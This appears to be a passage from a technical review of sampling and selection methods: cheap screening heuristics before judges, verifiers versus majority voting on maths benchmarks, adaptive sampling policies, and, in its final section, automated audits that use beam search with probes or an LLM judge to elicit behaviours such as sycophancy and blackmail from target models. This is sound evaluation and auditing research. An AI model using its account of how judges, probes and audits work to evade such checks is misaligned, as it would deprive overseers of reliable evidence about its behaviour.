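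Very different thresholds can have almost the same cost per hit. Selector A from the theory section has 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 90% recall at 10%. If it is used as the heuristic here, the strict threshold yields 5 hits from 2,000 samples for about 2,250 units (450 per hit), and the lenient one yields 9 hits for about 4,080 units (453 per hit). The lenient threshold seems the better choice in such a case, because it misses fewer hits at nearly the same cost per hit.

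When only a few checks are possible, the benefit of screening more samples depends on how the scores are distributed. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) analyses cheap screening of K records followed by careful checks on at most B of them. Benefit here means the reduction in uncertainty about the records, not the number of hits. One part of the benefit grows with the number of checks and the prevalence of informative records. Another grows like √(J × K × B), where J measures the quality of the screening, so screening four times as many records doubles that part. But if B is much smaller than K, a large gain of this kind requires heavy-tailed scores, where a few records score far above the rest. With light tails the gain is only logarithmic, much like the slow growth of m_N.

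In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) evaluated promising candidate prompts more thoroughly than weak ones. Their system, Automatic Prompt Engineer, first scored every prompt on a small part of the training data. It then scored the prompts above a threshold on a fresh part, and repeated this until only a few were left to score on the full set. They credited earlier work with similar schemes.

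### The hits that screening misses

A heuristic usually misses the same kinds of hit every time, so drawing more samples doesn't make up for them. A search for "you're right" discards every reply that says "5, as you say", however many samples are drawn. If such replies make up a fifth of the hits, the heuristic can have 80% recall and still produce a collection with none of them. If it discarded the two hits at random instead, drawing 25% more samples would replace them with others of the same kinds.

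Recall can also differ between prompts. An average of 80% could mean 100% on four prompts out of five and 0% on the fifth. An auditor who screens replies to the fifth prompt would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the model never agrees with the false claim in that prompt.

Judging some of the discarded samples is a weak safeguard when hits are rare. In the example, judging a random 5% of the discards takes about 95 calls, which cost nearly as much as judging everything that passed, and would find a missed hit only about 10% of the time. If none of the 95 is a hit, the hit rate among the discards could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level, six times the hit rate of the whole batch.

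Measuring recall is more efficient on prompts where the behaviour is common. With 50 confirmed hits, an estimated recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a useful heuristic from one near the 14% break-even. A person can also read the missed hits to see what they have in common. The estimate applies to prompts where the behaviour is rare only if the hits there resemble the common ones, which is hard to verify before finding some.

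### False hits and shared mistakes

Screening also improves precision when the judge wrongly passes some non-hits. Suppose the judge passes every hit and 1% of non-hits. Judging all 2,000 samples then yields about 20 false hits and 10 true ones, a precision of 33%. After screening, the judge evaluates only about 100 non-hits and passes about one of them, along with 8 true hits, which raises precision to 89%.

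This large improvement assumes that the heuristic and the judge make independent mistakes on non-hits. Let g be the share of the judge's false positives that the heuristic also passes. Screening leaves about 20 × g false hits, and under independence g equals the heuristic's false-positive rate of 5%. If g is 50%, about 10 false hits remain alongside the 8 true ones, and precision is 45%. If g is 100%, all 20 remain and precision drops to 29%, which is lower than without screening. Screening improves precision only if g is below the heuristic's recall.

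A small correlation between the two selectors' mistakes on non-hits is enough to undo most of the benefit. A g of 50% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.21. Both kinds of mistake are rare, so even a weak correlation makes them coincide far more often than they would by chance.

A heuristic and a judge could make the same mistakes. The reply "You're right to subtract, but the answer is 6" passes a word match for "you're right", and its friendly opening might also mislead a careless judge. Pairing the judge with a probe trained on its labels is even more doubtful, since the probe may have learned to reproduce the judge's errors. A heuristic that checks the number in the final answer seems less likely to fail on the same replies as a judge that reacts to tone.

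About 100 human-labeled non-hits that passed the heuristic are enough to test whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the heuristic's. When the judge scores them, it should wrongly pass about one if the mistakes are independent, and about ten if g is 50%. Testing the judge only on randomly chosen non-hits would not reveal dependence, because the heuristic would have discarded 95% of them.

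Correlated mistakes on true hits are less harmful. If the judge recognises only 90% of hits and its errors are independent of the heuristic's, 7.2 of the original 10 hits remain after both stages. If the judge misses only hits that the heuristic has already discarded, 8 remain.

### Two pipelines that run cheap checks first

Builders of training data often run a mechanical check that takes little compute before using a judge. *CRAFT* (Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues, 2026) did this for a coding agent that answers questions about advertising data. Models generated over 100,000 candidate examples, each with a plan and code. The first check removed 42,100 whose code failed or timed out, and the second removed 20,500 with empty or incomplete output. Several language models then judged the rest for mismatches between the request, the plan and the code, rejecting 22,300 and leaving 15,100.

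The judges therefore had to read only about 37,400 examples, which cut the number of calls by 63%. The filter probably removed few good examples, because code that doesn't run is rarely a good example of working code, although a timeout or a failed connection can also make sound code fail. Few behaviours can be checked this way. Sycophancy, for example, has no mechanical test as reliable as running the code.

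Filtering candidates before judging saved much less in *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where the candidates were programming tasks for training rather than model outputs. Each task consists of a bug description, a reference fix, and tests meant to fail before the fix and pass after it. Running the tests removed only 3,238 of 21,099 tasks, leaving 17,861 for a judge to examine. The judge was an agent that could write plausible but wrong fixes and run the tests on them, so it took far more computation than a single reading.

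The judge found that 5,351 of those tasks (30.0%) had tests that a wrong fix could pass. It rejected about 58% of the tasks in all, including some whose tests required the wrong thing or whose reference fix didn't solve the problem. It kept 7,500, of which 1,233 first needed a rewritten description. Liu and colleagues later recovered some of the tasks with loose tests by making those tests stricter.

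The judges rejected about 60% of what passed the cheap checks in CRAFT and 58% in Arctic-SWE. If the judges were right, most of what passed those checks was unsuitable. Screening made the judge affordable in CRAFT, but the cheap checks could not have replaced the judge in either pipeline.

### Policies that adapt as results arrive

A fixed plan sets the number of samples and judge calls before anyone knows the hit rate or how well the heuristic works on a given prompt. An adaptive policy estimates some of this during the search.

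Dughmi and colleagues propose a method called ADAP, which works in rounds of growing size. Each round draws new samples, adds them to the pool of unjudged samples, ranks the pool by the heuristic's score, and sends the top few to the judge. The search stops at the first confirmed hit. If a judge call uses 10 units of the budget and a sample uses 1, the first round draws 8 samples and judges up to 6. The second draws 32 more and judges up to 12, the third draws 64 and judges up to 24, and both numbers double each round after that.

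From the second round on, ADAP spends about 79% of its money on judging, whereas the best policy in the running example would spend 35%. The extra judging protects against a poor heuristic. If higher heuristic scores never mean a lower chance of a hit, ADAP's average cost is provably at most 154 times that of a policy that knows everything in advance. This bound is far too loose for planning a budget, but it holds for every prompt, however rare its hits.

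The measured results are much better. On problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, ADAP used 2.9 times less budget than the most economical fixed policy that solved every problem, and on LiveCodeBench programming problems it used 5.5 times less. With ADAP's average budget, the best fixed policy succeeded in 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88% on LiveCodeBench. Part of the advantage comes from requiring every problem to be solved, which forces a fixed policy to use the hardest problem's budget on all of them. The comparison also left out problems for which no sample was correct. In a search for misbehaviour, nobody knows beforehand whether a prompt can produce a hit, so the search also needs a budget limit.

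Another approach divides a fixed number of samples among several prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) starts by drawing the same number of samples for each prompt and scoring them with a reward model, a model trained to rate replies. It uses those scores to estimate how much each prompt's best score would improve with one more sample, two more, and so on. It then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest expected improvement.

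The paper's two-prompt example shows why it can help to give more samples to unsolved prompts. A sample solves one prompt 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts solved is 1.72. Drawing 10 samples for each and then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt is still unsolved raises it to 1.87.

In the main experiments, five prompts shared 600 samples, and the first round used 450 of them (75%). With equal budgets, adaptive allocation won a median of 54–62% of comparisons with an even split, depending on the models; 50% would mean no advantage. It also did about as well as even splits that had 20% more samples, so it needed about one sixth fewer samples for similar results.

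The method suits smooth scores much better than rare yes-or-no behaviours. At a hit rate of 0.5%, a first round of 90 samples contains no hit 64% of the time, so it often gives no information about where to sample next. The right allocation also depends on the goal. In the two-prompt example, the remaining 30 samples should go to the hard prompt if the goal is one hit per prompt, but to the easy prompt if the goal is as many hits as possible, since they would yield 28.5 more hits there on average, compared with 1.5 on the hard prompt.

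When the goal is to measure behaviour, extra samples are most useful where the result is uncertain. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many prompts in a set produce a behaviour more often than a chosen threshold. The method keeps a probability distribution over how often each prompt produces the behaviour. At each step, it picks the prompt where one more judged sample should most reduce uncertainty about the count, then draws and judges that sample and updates the distribution. It judges each sample only once, even if the verdict is doubtful.

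Suppose the threshold is 50%, all hit rates were equally likely at the start, and five samples from each of two prompts have given no hits for the first and three for the second. The chance that the hit rate exceeds 50% is now 1.6% for the first prompt and 66% for the second. The next sample goes to the second prompt, because another reply to the first would be unlikely to change the count.

Compared with sampling all prompts equally, this method needed 43–44% fewer samples on two benchmarks for AI agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where a judge compares the replies of two models. In a separate study with graded judge scores, it reached the same accuracy with 81–88% less budget. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it showed no clear gain in estimating how many prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time, because nearly all the prompts behaved alike and there was no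 small group to focus the samples on. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the saving was 54–84%. A search for rare behaviour may well resemble the 95% case, with almost every prompt showing no hits after the first few samples.

Kher and colleagues also point out that if the judge's verdicts vary from call to call, the estimated rate reflects both the model and the judge. More samples make the estimate more precise but do not remove the judge's errors.

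A judge call can also check a single claim instead of a whole reply. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, look for claims that some candidate answers assert and others deny, so that one check raises some candidates and lowers others. Their method starts from a majority vote and repeatedly runs the check with the greatest expected improvement in the top score per unit of budget. A structured check uses 1 unit, a model's verdict on one claim uses 4, and a verdict on a whole answer uses 8.

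In an idealised case where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six exact claim checks identify the right candidate, while checking whole candidates takes 60 calls to succeed more than 95% of the time. The gains on medical image questions were far smaller. With 16 candidates and a budget of 16 units, accuracy was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points above majority vote on four data sets. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed budget and report no cost saving. Their method clearly beat checking randomly chosen claims on only one data set, where it could also request verdicts on whole answers and the random policy could not.

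Some of the cheapest checks favoured wrong answers. The method reverses these checks, but it learned which ones to reverse from the same data used to measure accuracy, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated. A screening heuristic that favoured wrong answers would do much more damage, because it would discard hits more often than non-hits.

The last policy addresses systematic errors in the cheap score. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best of several customer-service systems when a language model scores every case for, say, $0.01 and a person can audit a case for $0.20. They prove that no number of cheap scores can guarantee the right choice if the scores may be biased towards some systems. Averaging the audited cases doesn't solve the problem either, because the cheap score influenced which cases people audited.

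Ao and colleagues give every case a known chance of being audited, which never falls below a fixed minimum. The estimate for each system is its average cheap score plus a correction from the audits. Each audited case contributes the difference between the person's score and the cheap one, divided by that case's chance of an audit. The difference for a case with a 5% chance therefore counts 20 times, to represent similar cases that nobody audited. Ao and colleagues report that their methods needed substantially less human review in simulations and on service data sets. If one correct label is enough to score every system's output on a case, a single audit covers all the systems. For example, once a person has established that 18 − 12 = 6, that answer helps to grade every reply to the prompt.

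The same correction can be used to estimate a hit rate after screening. In the running example, suppose the judge makes no mistakes and reads every sample that passes, plus a random 5% of the discards. The unadjusted share of hits among the judged samples would be about 4%, eight times the true rate. Counting each hit from the discards 20 times gives the right answer on average, but a single run would usually give an estimate of 8 hits in the batch, and about one run in ten would give 28. Getting a reliable, unbiased estimate of a rare behaviour from one run therefore requires judging a much larger random share of the discards, which uses up part of what screening saved.

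## Experiments on maths and other tasks with known answers

Maths problems give the cleanest comparison of selectors, because a program can check every sample against the known answer. A hit here is a sample with the correct answer. Researchers can apply several selectors to the same pool of samples and compare each one with a perfect selector. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, people would first have to label the samples, and they often disagree about the labels.

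The easiest way to interpret a selector's accuracy is to divide its improvement over a random pick by a perfect selector's improvement, which gives the share of the possible gain that the selector achieves.

### How the selectors work

A majority vote returns the most frequent final answer, so a program must be able to extract the answers and match them. Nearly all the computation goes into drawing the samples. The vote works well when correct solutions agree and wrong ones give many different answers.

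Self-certainty is a confidence score for a single sample. For a sample of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, Kang and colleagues define it as

self-certainty = −(1 / (n × V)) × Σ ln(V × p),

where the sum runs over every vocabulary token at every position and p is that token's probability. The score is zero if the model finds all tokens equally likely, and it rises as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. A simpler measure of confidence is the average log-probability of the tokens in the sample. Kang and colleagues found that it separated correct from incorrect solutions poorly and favoured samples that contained no answer.

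On maths problems with clear final answers, picking the sample with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a vote over the same number of samples. Kang and colleagues therefore combined the two. They rank the N samples by self-certainty and give the sample with rank r a vote of weight (N − r + 1)^p, where p controls how much the ranking matters. Suppose five samples, from most to least certain, answer 6, 5, 6, 5 and 5. A plain vote returns 5, by three votes to two. With p = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 6 wins by 8 to 7. They report that the weighted vote consistently did better than the plain one on reasoning tasks.

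The small judge that Montgomery and colleagues found to need little compute is a discriminative verifier, which outputs only a score. To train it, they collected one answer from each of ten models to 32,000 maths problems and graded the answers with a program. They discarded problems on which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong. They then trained the verifier to score each correct answer above each incorrect answer to the same problem, which is what best-of-N requires.

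A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) score each solution by the probability of the word "Yes" at the end of the check. They can also average the scores from several checks of each solution, then return the solution with the highest average. For their trained verifiers, they gave GPT-4o the correct solution, had it write example checks, and kept only the checks with the right verdict.

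Montgomery and colleagues tested two ways of combining votes with a verifier's scores. A weighted vote adds up the scores for all samples with the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Pessimistic verification averages those scores, then subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers given by fewer samples.

### How much wrong verdicts cost

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) measured how selection gets worse as a verifier makes more mistakes. Hou used a one-billion-parameter model to generate 32 answers to each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a standard test set of grade-school maths questions. The perfect verifier was a program that compares each answer with the correct one. Hou then flipped some of its verdicts at random. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracies.

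| Selector, choosing among 32 samples | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0.209 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 44% |
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 | 100% |
| Verifier with 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% |
| Verifier with 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 14% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 | 1% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time beats the vote by less than eight percentage points, and one that is right 70% of the time does much worse than the vote. The format check is nearly useless because almost every answer passes it. On the GSM8K test questions, 94% of the model's answers had the required format but only 18% were correct.

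Hou attributes the losses to the close scores of candidates near the top of the ranking. False positives seem a simpler explanation, since each answer is either right or wrong. Flipping 10% of a verifier's verdicts gives it 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. If every question had a hit rate of 20.9%, 70% of the answers that pass would be correct, according to the precision formula for rejection sampling. The measured accuracy is lower because the correct answers are concentrated on the easier questions, and on 23% of questions none of the 32 samples is correct. Drawing more samples would help only a little, because the verifier only passes or fails each answer, so the choice among the passing answers is effectively random.

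Hou also used the same verifiers as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A 10% flip rate did almost no harm here, as two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement achieved with the perfect verifier. If a share ε of verdicts is flipped, the expected reward is (1 − 2ε) × truth + ε, so correct answers still get a higher reward on average. The training method subtracts the average reward for each group of samples and divides by the spread, which removes both the added ε and the factor (1 − 2ε). The remaining noise averages out over many samples, whereas selection depends on a single verdict.

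Random flips are a mild kind of error, though. A learned verifier tends to make the same mistake on similar answers, and averaging doesn't remove such mistakes. Training on the format check, an extreme example, kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement in the two runs.

### The budget at which a verifier overtakes the vote

Hou compared selectors on the same number of samples, which ignores the cost of the verifier. Singhi and colleagues compared them at equal compute. They used the same model to solve and to check, so the cost of S solutions with V checks each is

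S × (1 + λ × V),

measured in solutions, where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Their trained verifiers wrote checks up to twice as long as a solution, so λ was 2. With 32 checks, every solution therefore costs 65 times as much as it would in a vote. The formula also leaves out the compute needed to read the solution, which slightly favours the verifier.

When compared by number of solutions, the verifier with 32 checks looked very efficient because it matched the vote with a quarter as many. At equal compute, the vote was better at small budgets. The table shows how much more compute the verifier needed than the vote. AIME is a demanding high-school competition, and MATH is a set of easier competition problems.

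| Model and problems | Compute to match the vote's best result | Largest reported improvement | Compute for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double the accuracy | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

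The verifier is worth using mainly after the vote has stopped improving, which happened at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Before that point, it is better to use compute for more solutions than for checks. After it, the best policy increases both, but solutions faster. Singhi and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute is best used to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each.

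These ratios depend heavily on the verifier. A trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. QwQ-32B, the only model in the table trained to reason at length, needed the least extra compute for its improvement. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the exact ratios are probably out of date.

Discriminative verifiers are easier to justify because they take so little compute and time. The one that Montgomery and colleagues trained adds proportionally even less to the waiting time than to the compute. It scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes to generate them. They report accuracy, in per cent, on two years of AIME, a newer set of maths problems (LiveBench Math), and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

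| Selector, choosing among 32 samples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Verifier's highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the verifier did worse than the vote on all three sets of maths problems. On AIME, its accuracy levelled off early as the number of samples grew and eventually fell, which is the over-optimisation that theory predicts when some wrong answers get very high scores. Combining the verifier with the vote largely prevents this, because one overrated answer can't outweigh many samples that agree on another. The combined methods beat the plain vote on all four sets, but the advantage is small. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a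 lead of 2.5 points is less than one problem.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared these combined methods with a generative verifier on AIME 2025. With two checks per solution, the generative verifier outperformed them only above 2.2 × 10^16 arithmetic operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. That is enough compute to sample about 35 solutions. With one check per solution, it didn't outperform them at any number of solutions up to 128.

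A verifier can also save compute by determining when to stop sampling. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier to compare two solutions, write an explanation, and rate each from 0 to 10. Their procedure samples two solutions, then samples more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. The procedure was more accurate than a vote when the maximum number of solutions was small and about equally accurate when it was large. On AIME 2025, with solutions from Qwen3-32B, it reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens the vote used.

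Part of that saving probably comes from stopping early, which a vote can do too. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) tested a vote that stops once one answer is far enough ahead. On GSM8K, it was correct 75.6% of the time with about 8 samples per question, compared with 75.4% for a vote over about 32. Garg and colleagues compared their procedure only with a vote that always uses its full number of samples, so it is hard to judge how much of the saving comes from the verifier.

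Checking individual steps of a solution takes even more tokens. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that checks the steps and either certifies an answer or declines to. The verifier wrote 44,761 tokens per problem, about as many as 8.5 sampled solutions, or 19 if the tokens it read are also counted. Over three runs it certified 105 answers, of which 92 (88%) were correct. A vote over eight samples, which also declined doubtful problems, accepted 35 answers, of which 29 (83%) were correct. The difference in accuracy amounts to fewer than two answers out of 35.

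### When most samples are wrong

A vote selects the most common answer, so it can be worse than a single sample. Suppose 30% of samples give the correct answer and 40% give the same wrong one. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but the chance that a vote is right falls towards zero as the number of samples grows. If 60% of samples are correct, that chance rises towards 100%. The average effect of voting on a test set therefore depends on the mix of questions.

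*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. On one group of 151 problems, a vote over 64 samples from a Qwen model was slightly less accurate overall than a single sample. A rule that used agreement among the first eight samples as a warning sign that voting might hurt reduced the average number drawn from 64 to between 40 and 46. It didn't raise accuracy, presumably because samples can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer as on a right one.

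Korman measured how much a verifier helps on such questions. The verifier is an inverse model, which learns to reconstruct the reasoning from a question and its answer. It scores a sample by calculating how likely the sample's reasoning would be if its answer were correct. This takes a single pass, without generating any text. Korman trained the verifier on correct solutions and trained it to assign lower likelihoods to the reasoning in incorrect ones.

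The test used 32 samples per question from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It included only questions with at least one correct and one incorrect sample. In Countdown, the second task, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

| Questions | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most samples wrong (1,387) | 0.929 | 0.388 | 0.196 |
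| Countdown, most samples right (2,096) | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.816 |
| GSM8K, most samples wrong (141) | 0.383 | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| GSM8K, most samples right (331) | 0.927 | 0.997 | 0.848 |

On GSM8K, the inverse model answered about 27 more questions correctly than the vote did where most samples were wrong, but about 23 fewer where most were right. Its overall accuracy was 76.5%, against 75.4% for the vote, a difference Korman considers within noise. A single average can therefore hide a large gain on hard questions and an almost equal loss on easy ones.

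In the Countdown results, the vote was right twice as often as a random pick, which contradicts Korman's claim that a vote can do no better than a random pick when the correct answers are in the minority. A correct answer found in less than half of the samples can still win the vote if the wrong samples are spread over many different answers.

The inverse model's success on Countdown is also less impressive because the answer is an expression, which a simple program could check perfectly and which reveals most of the reasoning that led to it. A GSM8K answer is a single number and reveals much less. Even picking the sample with the shortest reasoning worked well on Countdown, where it was correct 86.9% of the time. On GSM8K the same rule was correct 69.9% of the time, less often than the vote. Picking by the model's own log-probability was correct 63.1% of the time on GSM8K, slightly below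 the 63.8% for a random pick.

Singhi and colleagues also saw the largest benefit on difficult problems. At large budgets, their trained verifier outperformed the vote by up to a relative 30% on the hardest level of MATH. A good verifier therefore helps most when correct answers are rare, provided it doesn't simply agree with the majority.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B as a verifier of its own answers. The model answered multiple-choice questions about videos eight times each, then watched each video again and picked one of its answers. On TempCompass, one of five sets of questions, it picked the most common answer 95.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 0.9 points higher than majority voting's, a difference within noise. A perfect selector would have overruled the vote on about 11% of the questions, where the vote was wrong and at least one sample was right.

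Muse Spark 1.1, a stronger model from another company, raised accuracy on the same questions from 79.2% to 87.2% by choosing among the samples. However, it scored about one point higher when it answered the questions itself without seeing them. The improvement came from its ability to solve the questions, and choosing among another model's answers added nothing. A verifier's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the samples were needed.

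The vote was harder for verifiers to beat on Video-Holmes, a set of reasoning questions with six options. A single sample was right 55.6% of the time, the vote 58.9%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the five verifiers compared there, 62.0%. At least one of the eight samples was right on 78.8% of questions, so GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 28% of the possible gain over a single sample. Its 3.1-point lead over the vote is uncertain, because the study doesn't claim a gain on this set under stricter scoring that gives no credit for answers outside the pool. The weakest model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 7.1 points below the vote. On another set of questions, it chose the first option too often.

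Multiple-choice questions also inflate a perfect selector's score. A model that guessed at random among six options would pick the correct letter at least once in eight tries 77% of the time, almost as often as Qwen3.5-27B did. A verifier has little basis for recognising a lucky guess as correct, so part of the gap between real and perfect selectors on Video-Holmes may be impossible to close. Numerical answers largely avoid this problem because a random guess is seldom right.

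No verifier in the study improved on the vote when the vote was right on more than about 87% of questions. This threshold comes from only two pools of answers, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Applying the results to open-ended behaviour

A program can group replies to "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" by the number they give, but replies to a user's mistaken view of history may have no short answer to extract. In universal self-consistency, an alternative to a majority vote, a model reads all the samples and chooses the one most consistent with the rest. Kang and colleagues found this ineffective with small models, and they cite earlier results on GSM8K in which its accuracy fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16.

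Even when answers can be matched, a vote discards rare behaviour, and so do the combined methods. With the setting that Montgomery and colleagues recommend, pessimistic verification subtracts 0.87 from the score of an answer that appears once in 32 samples, but only 0.08 if the answer appears 20 times. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the rare answer has almost no chance of being chosen. This penalty protects against overrated wrong answers in maths, but in an audit it would discard the replies that the auditor wants.

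Confidence scores don't depend on finding answers that match, and Kang and colleagues report that self-certainty also improves on greedy decoding in open-ended tasks. But their benchmarks cover maths, code reasoning and code generation, so even the open-ended tasks have right and wrong solutions. In a search for rare behaviour, ranking by average log-probability would probably be counterproductive, since it tends to favour the replies the model is most likely to write.

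Verifiers that score each sample separately transfer better to a search for rare behaviour, because a reply's score doesn't depend on how many others resemble it. Their precision still falls as hits become rarer. Korman's questions where most samples were wrong come closest to such a search, but about 20% of those samples were correct.

The budgets at which verifiers overtook the vote don't apply to a search for rare behaviour. In maths, a verifier has to beat the vote, which is a strong method and needs nothing beyond the samples. In a search for rare behaviour, it has to beat only random choice and simple heuristics such as word matches, so it can be worth using at much smaller budgets. But Montgomery and colleagues trained their small verifier on thousands of problems that a program had graded. For most behaviours, people or a larger judge would have to provide those labels.

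A strong model can also replace a weak one on maths questions, as Muse Spark 1.1 could have done on TempCompass, but it can't replace the model under study in an audit, because its own reply to the user wouldn't show how that model behaves. Samples from the model under study are therefore always necessary. In an audit, the judge only has to recognise the behaviour, not produce it, and for a false claim such as 18 − 12 = 5 that may be much easier than solving a competition problem.

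## Experiments on audits guided by judges, probes and chance

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so a choice among samples also affects which samples come later. This doesn't happen on a maths problem, where every sample answers the same question. A multi-turn audit requires this choice repeatedly, and the selector can be a judge, a probe or chance.

### How an automated audit works

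An automated audit uses three language models. An auditor writes the user's turns, the target model under study replies, and a judge scores the conversation for the behaviour being audited. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the open-source tool that has become the standard for such audits. Its auditor starts from a written scenario and, according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, can return to an earlier turn and try another continuation.

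A sample here is one continuation of the conversation: a user's turn and the target model's reply. In Petri, the auditor is also the selector, because it decides when to abandon one continuation and try another.

Jao and Lampinen separate these two jobs. Their auditor only writes user messages, and a procedure called beam search selects which branches of the conversation to keep. At each turn, the auditor writes two messages for each of four branches, the target model replies to all eight, and a selector picks four continuations to keep. Over 12 turns, the target model writes 96 replies.

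The experiments compared four selectors in this search: random choice, two kinds of probe, and a judge. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each continuation and forecast how strongly the target model would show the behaviour in the coming turns. The search used the median of three forecasts. The baseline was a standard Petri audit with the same budget of auditor and target tokens.

After each audit, a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every reply from 0 to 1. The audit's result is the highest of these scores, called the peak score. The target models were Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Jao and Lampinen ran ten audits for each combination of method, model size and behaviour. The 18 behaviours include sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare.

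### Training a probe to predict later turns

A continuation can be worth keeping before the behaviour appears in it. Jao and Lampinen therefore trained their probes to predict a value that includes later scores:

value of a turn = judge's score for that turn + 0.9 × value of the next turn.

The last turn's value is its own score. If the judge scores three successive turns 0, 0.2 and 0.8, their values are 0.83, 0.92 and 0.80. The first turn shows no sign of the behaviour but gets a high value because of the later turns' scores.

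Some turns in the training audits have several continuations. The Expected Value Probe learns from the average of their values and the Max Value Probe from the highest. If a turn scores 0 and its two continuations have values of 0.9 and 0.1, its value is 0.45 under the first rule and 0.81 under the second.

Jao and Lampinen averaged the target model's activations at one layer over all tokens in the user's turn and the reply. The probe is a linear function of that average, fitted by least squares. They trained one probe of each kind for every combination of behaviour and model size, and used separate data to choose the layer.

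The training target doesn't quite match the measure of success. With a discount of 0.9, a conversation that scores 0.5 on all 12 turns has a value of about 3.6 at the first turn, while one that scores 0 until the last turn and then 1.0 has a value of 0.31. The second conversation has the higher peak score, but the probes learn to rate the first higher. Jao and Lampinen tried no other discount. A target based on the highest later score might work better.

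### Peak scores for each selector

The table shows the average peak score over the 18 behaviours. The 95% margins of error are between 0.07 and 0.11.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Petri audit | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
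| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Comparing methods behaviour by behaviour is more precise, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. On this measure, beam search with random choice beat the standard audit by 0.24 ± 0.11 on the smallest model and by about 0.15 ± 0.10 on the other two. Choosing with probes instead of at random added another 0.06 to 0.10 at every model size, and none of the error ranges for these differences included zero. Roughly two thirds of the probes' lead over the standard audit therefore came from the search procedure, which needs no selector.

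The probes' average scores were within about 0.05 of the judge's in every comparison. The judge scored 0.05 ± 0.04 higher than the Expected Value Probe on the 4B model, and lower by the same amount on the 27B model. The Max Value Probe and the judge were statistically indistinguishable at every model size.

At 27B, the largest model size, the judge's lead over random choice was only 0.04 ± 0.07, so the 288 calls to a strong model may not have helped. It is unclear why the judge did worse there, but chance is a plausible explanation, since the experiment covered only 18 behaviours and the judge clearly beat random choice at the other two sizes.

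### Why random choice does so well

Jao and Lampinen attribute beam search's success to its breadth and to re-scoring competing branches at each turn. Random selection doesn't use scores, so breadth is the more likely cause when branches are chosen that way. In the standard audit, the auditor can continue an unpromising conversation for many turns before rolling it back, while beam search always has three other branches in progress.

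Part of the lead over the standard audit could also come from the number of scored replies. If the standard audit produced fewer replies for the same tokens, it had fewer chances of a lucky high score. Reply count can't explain the differences among the beam searches, which all have 96 scored replies.

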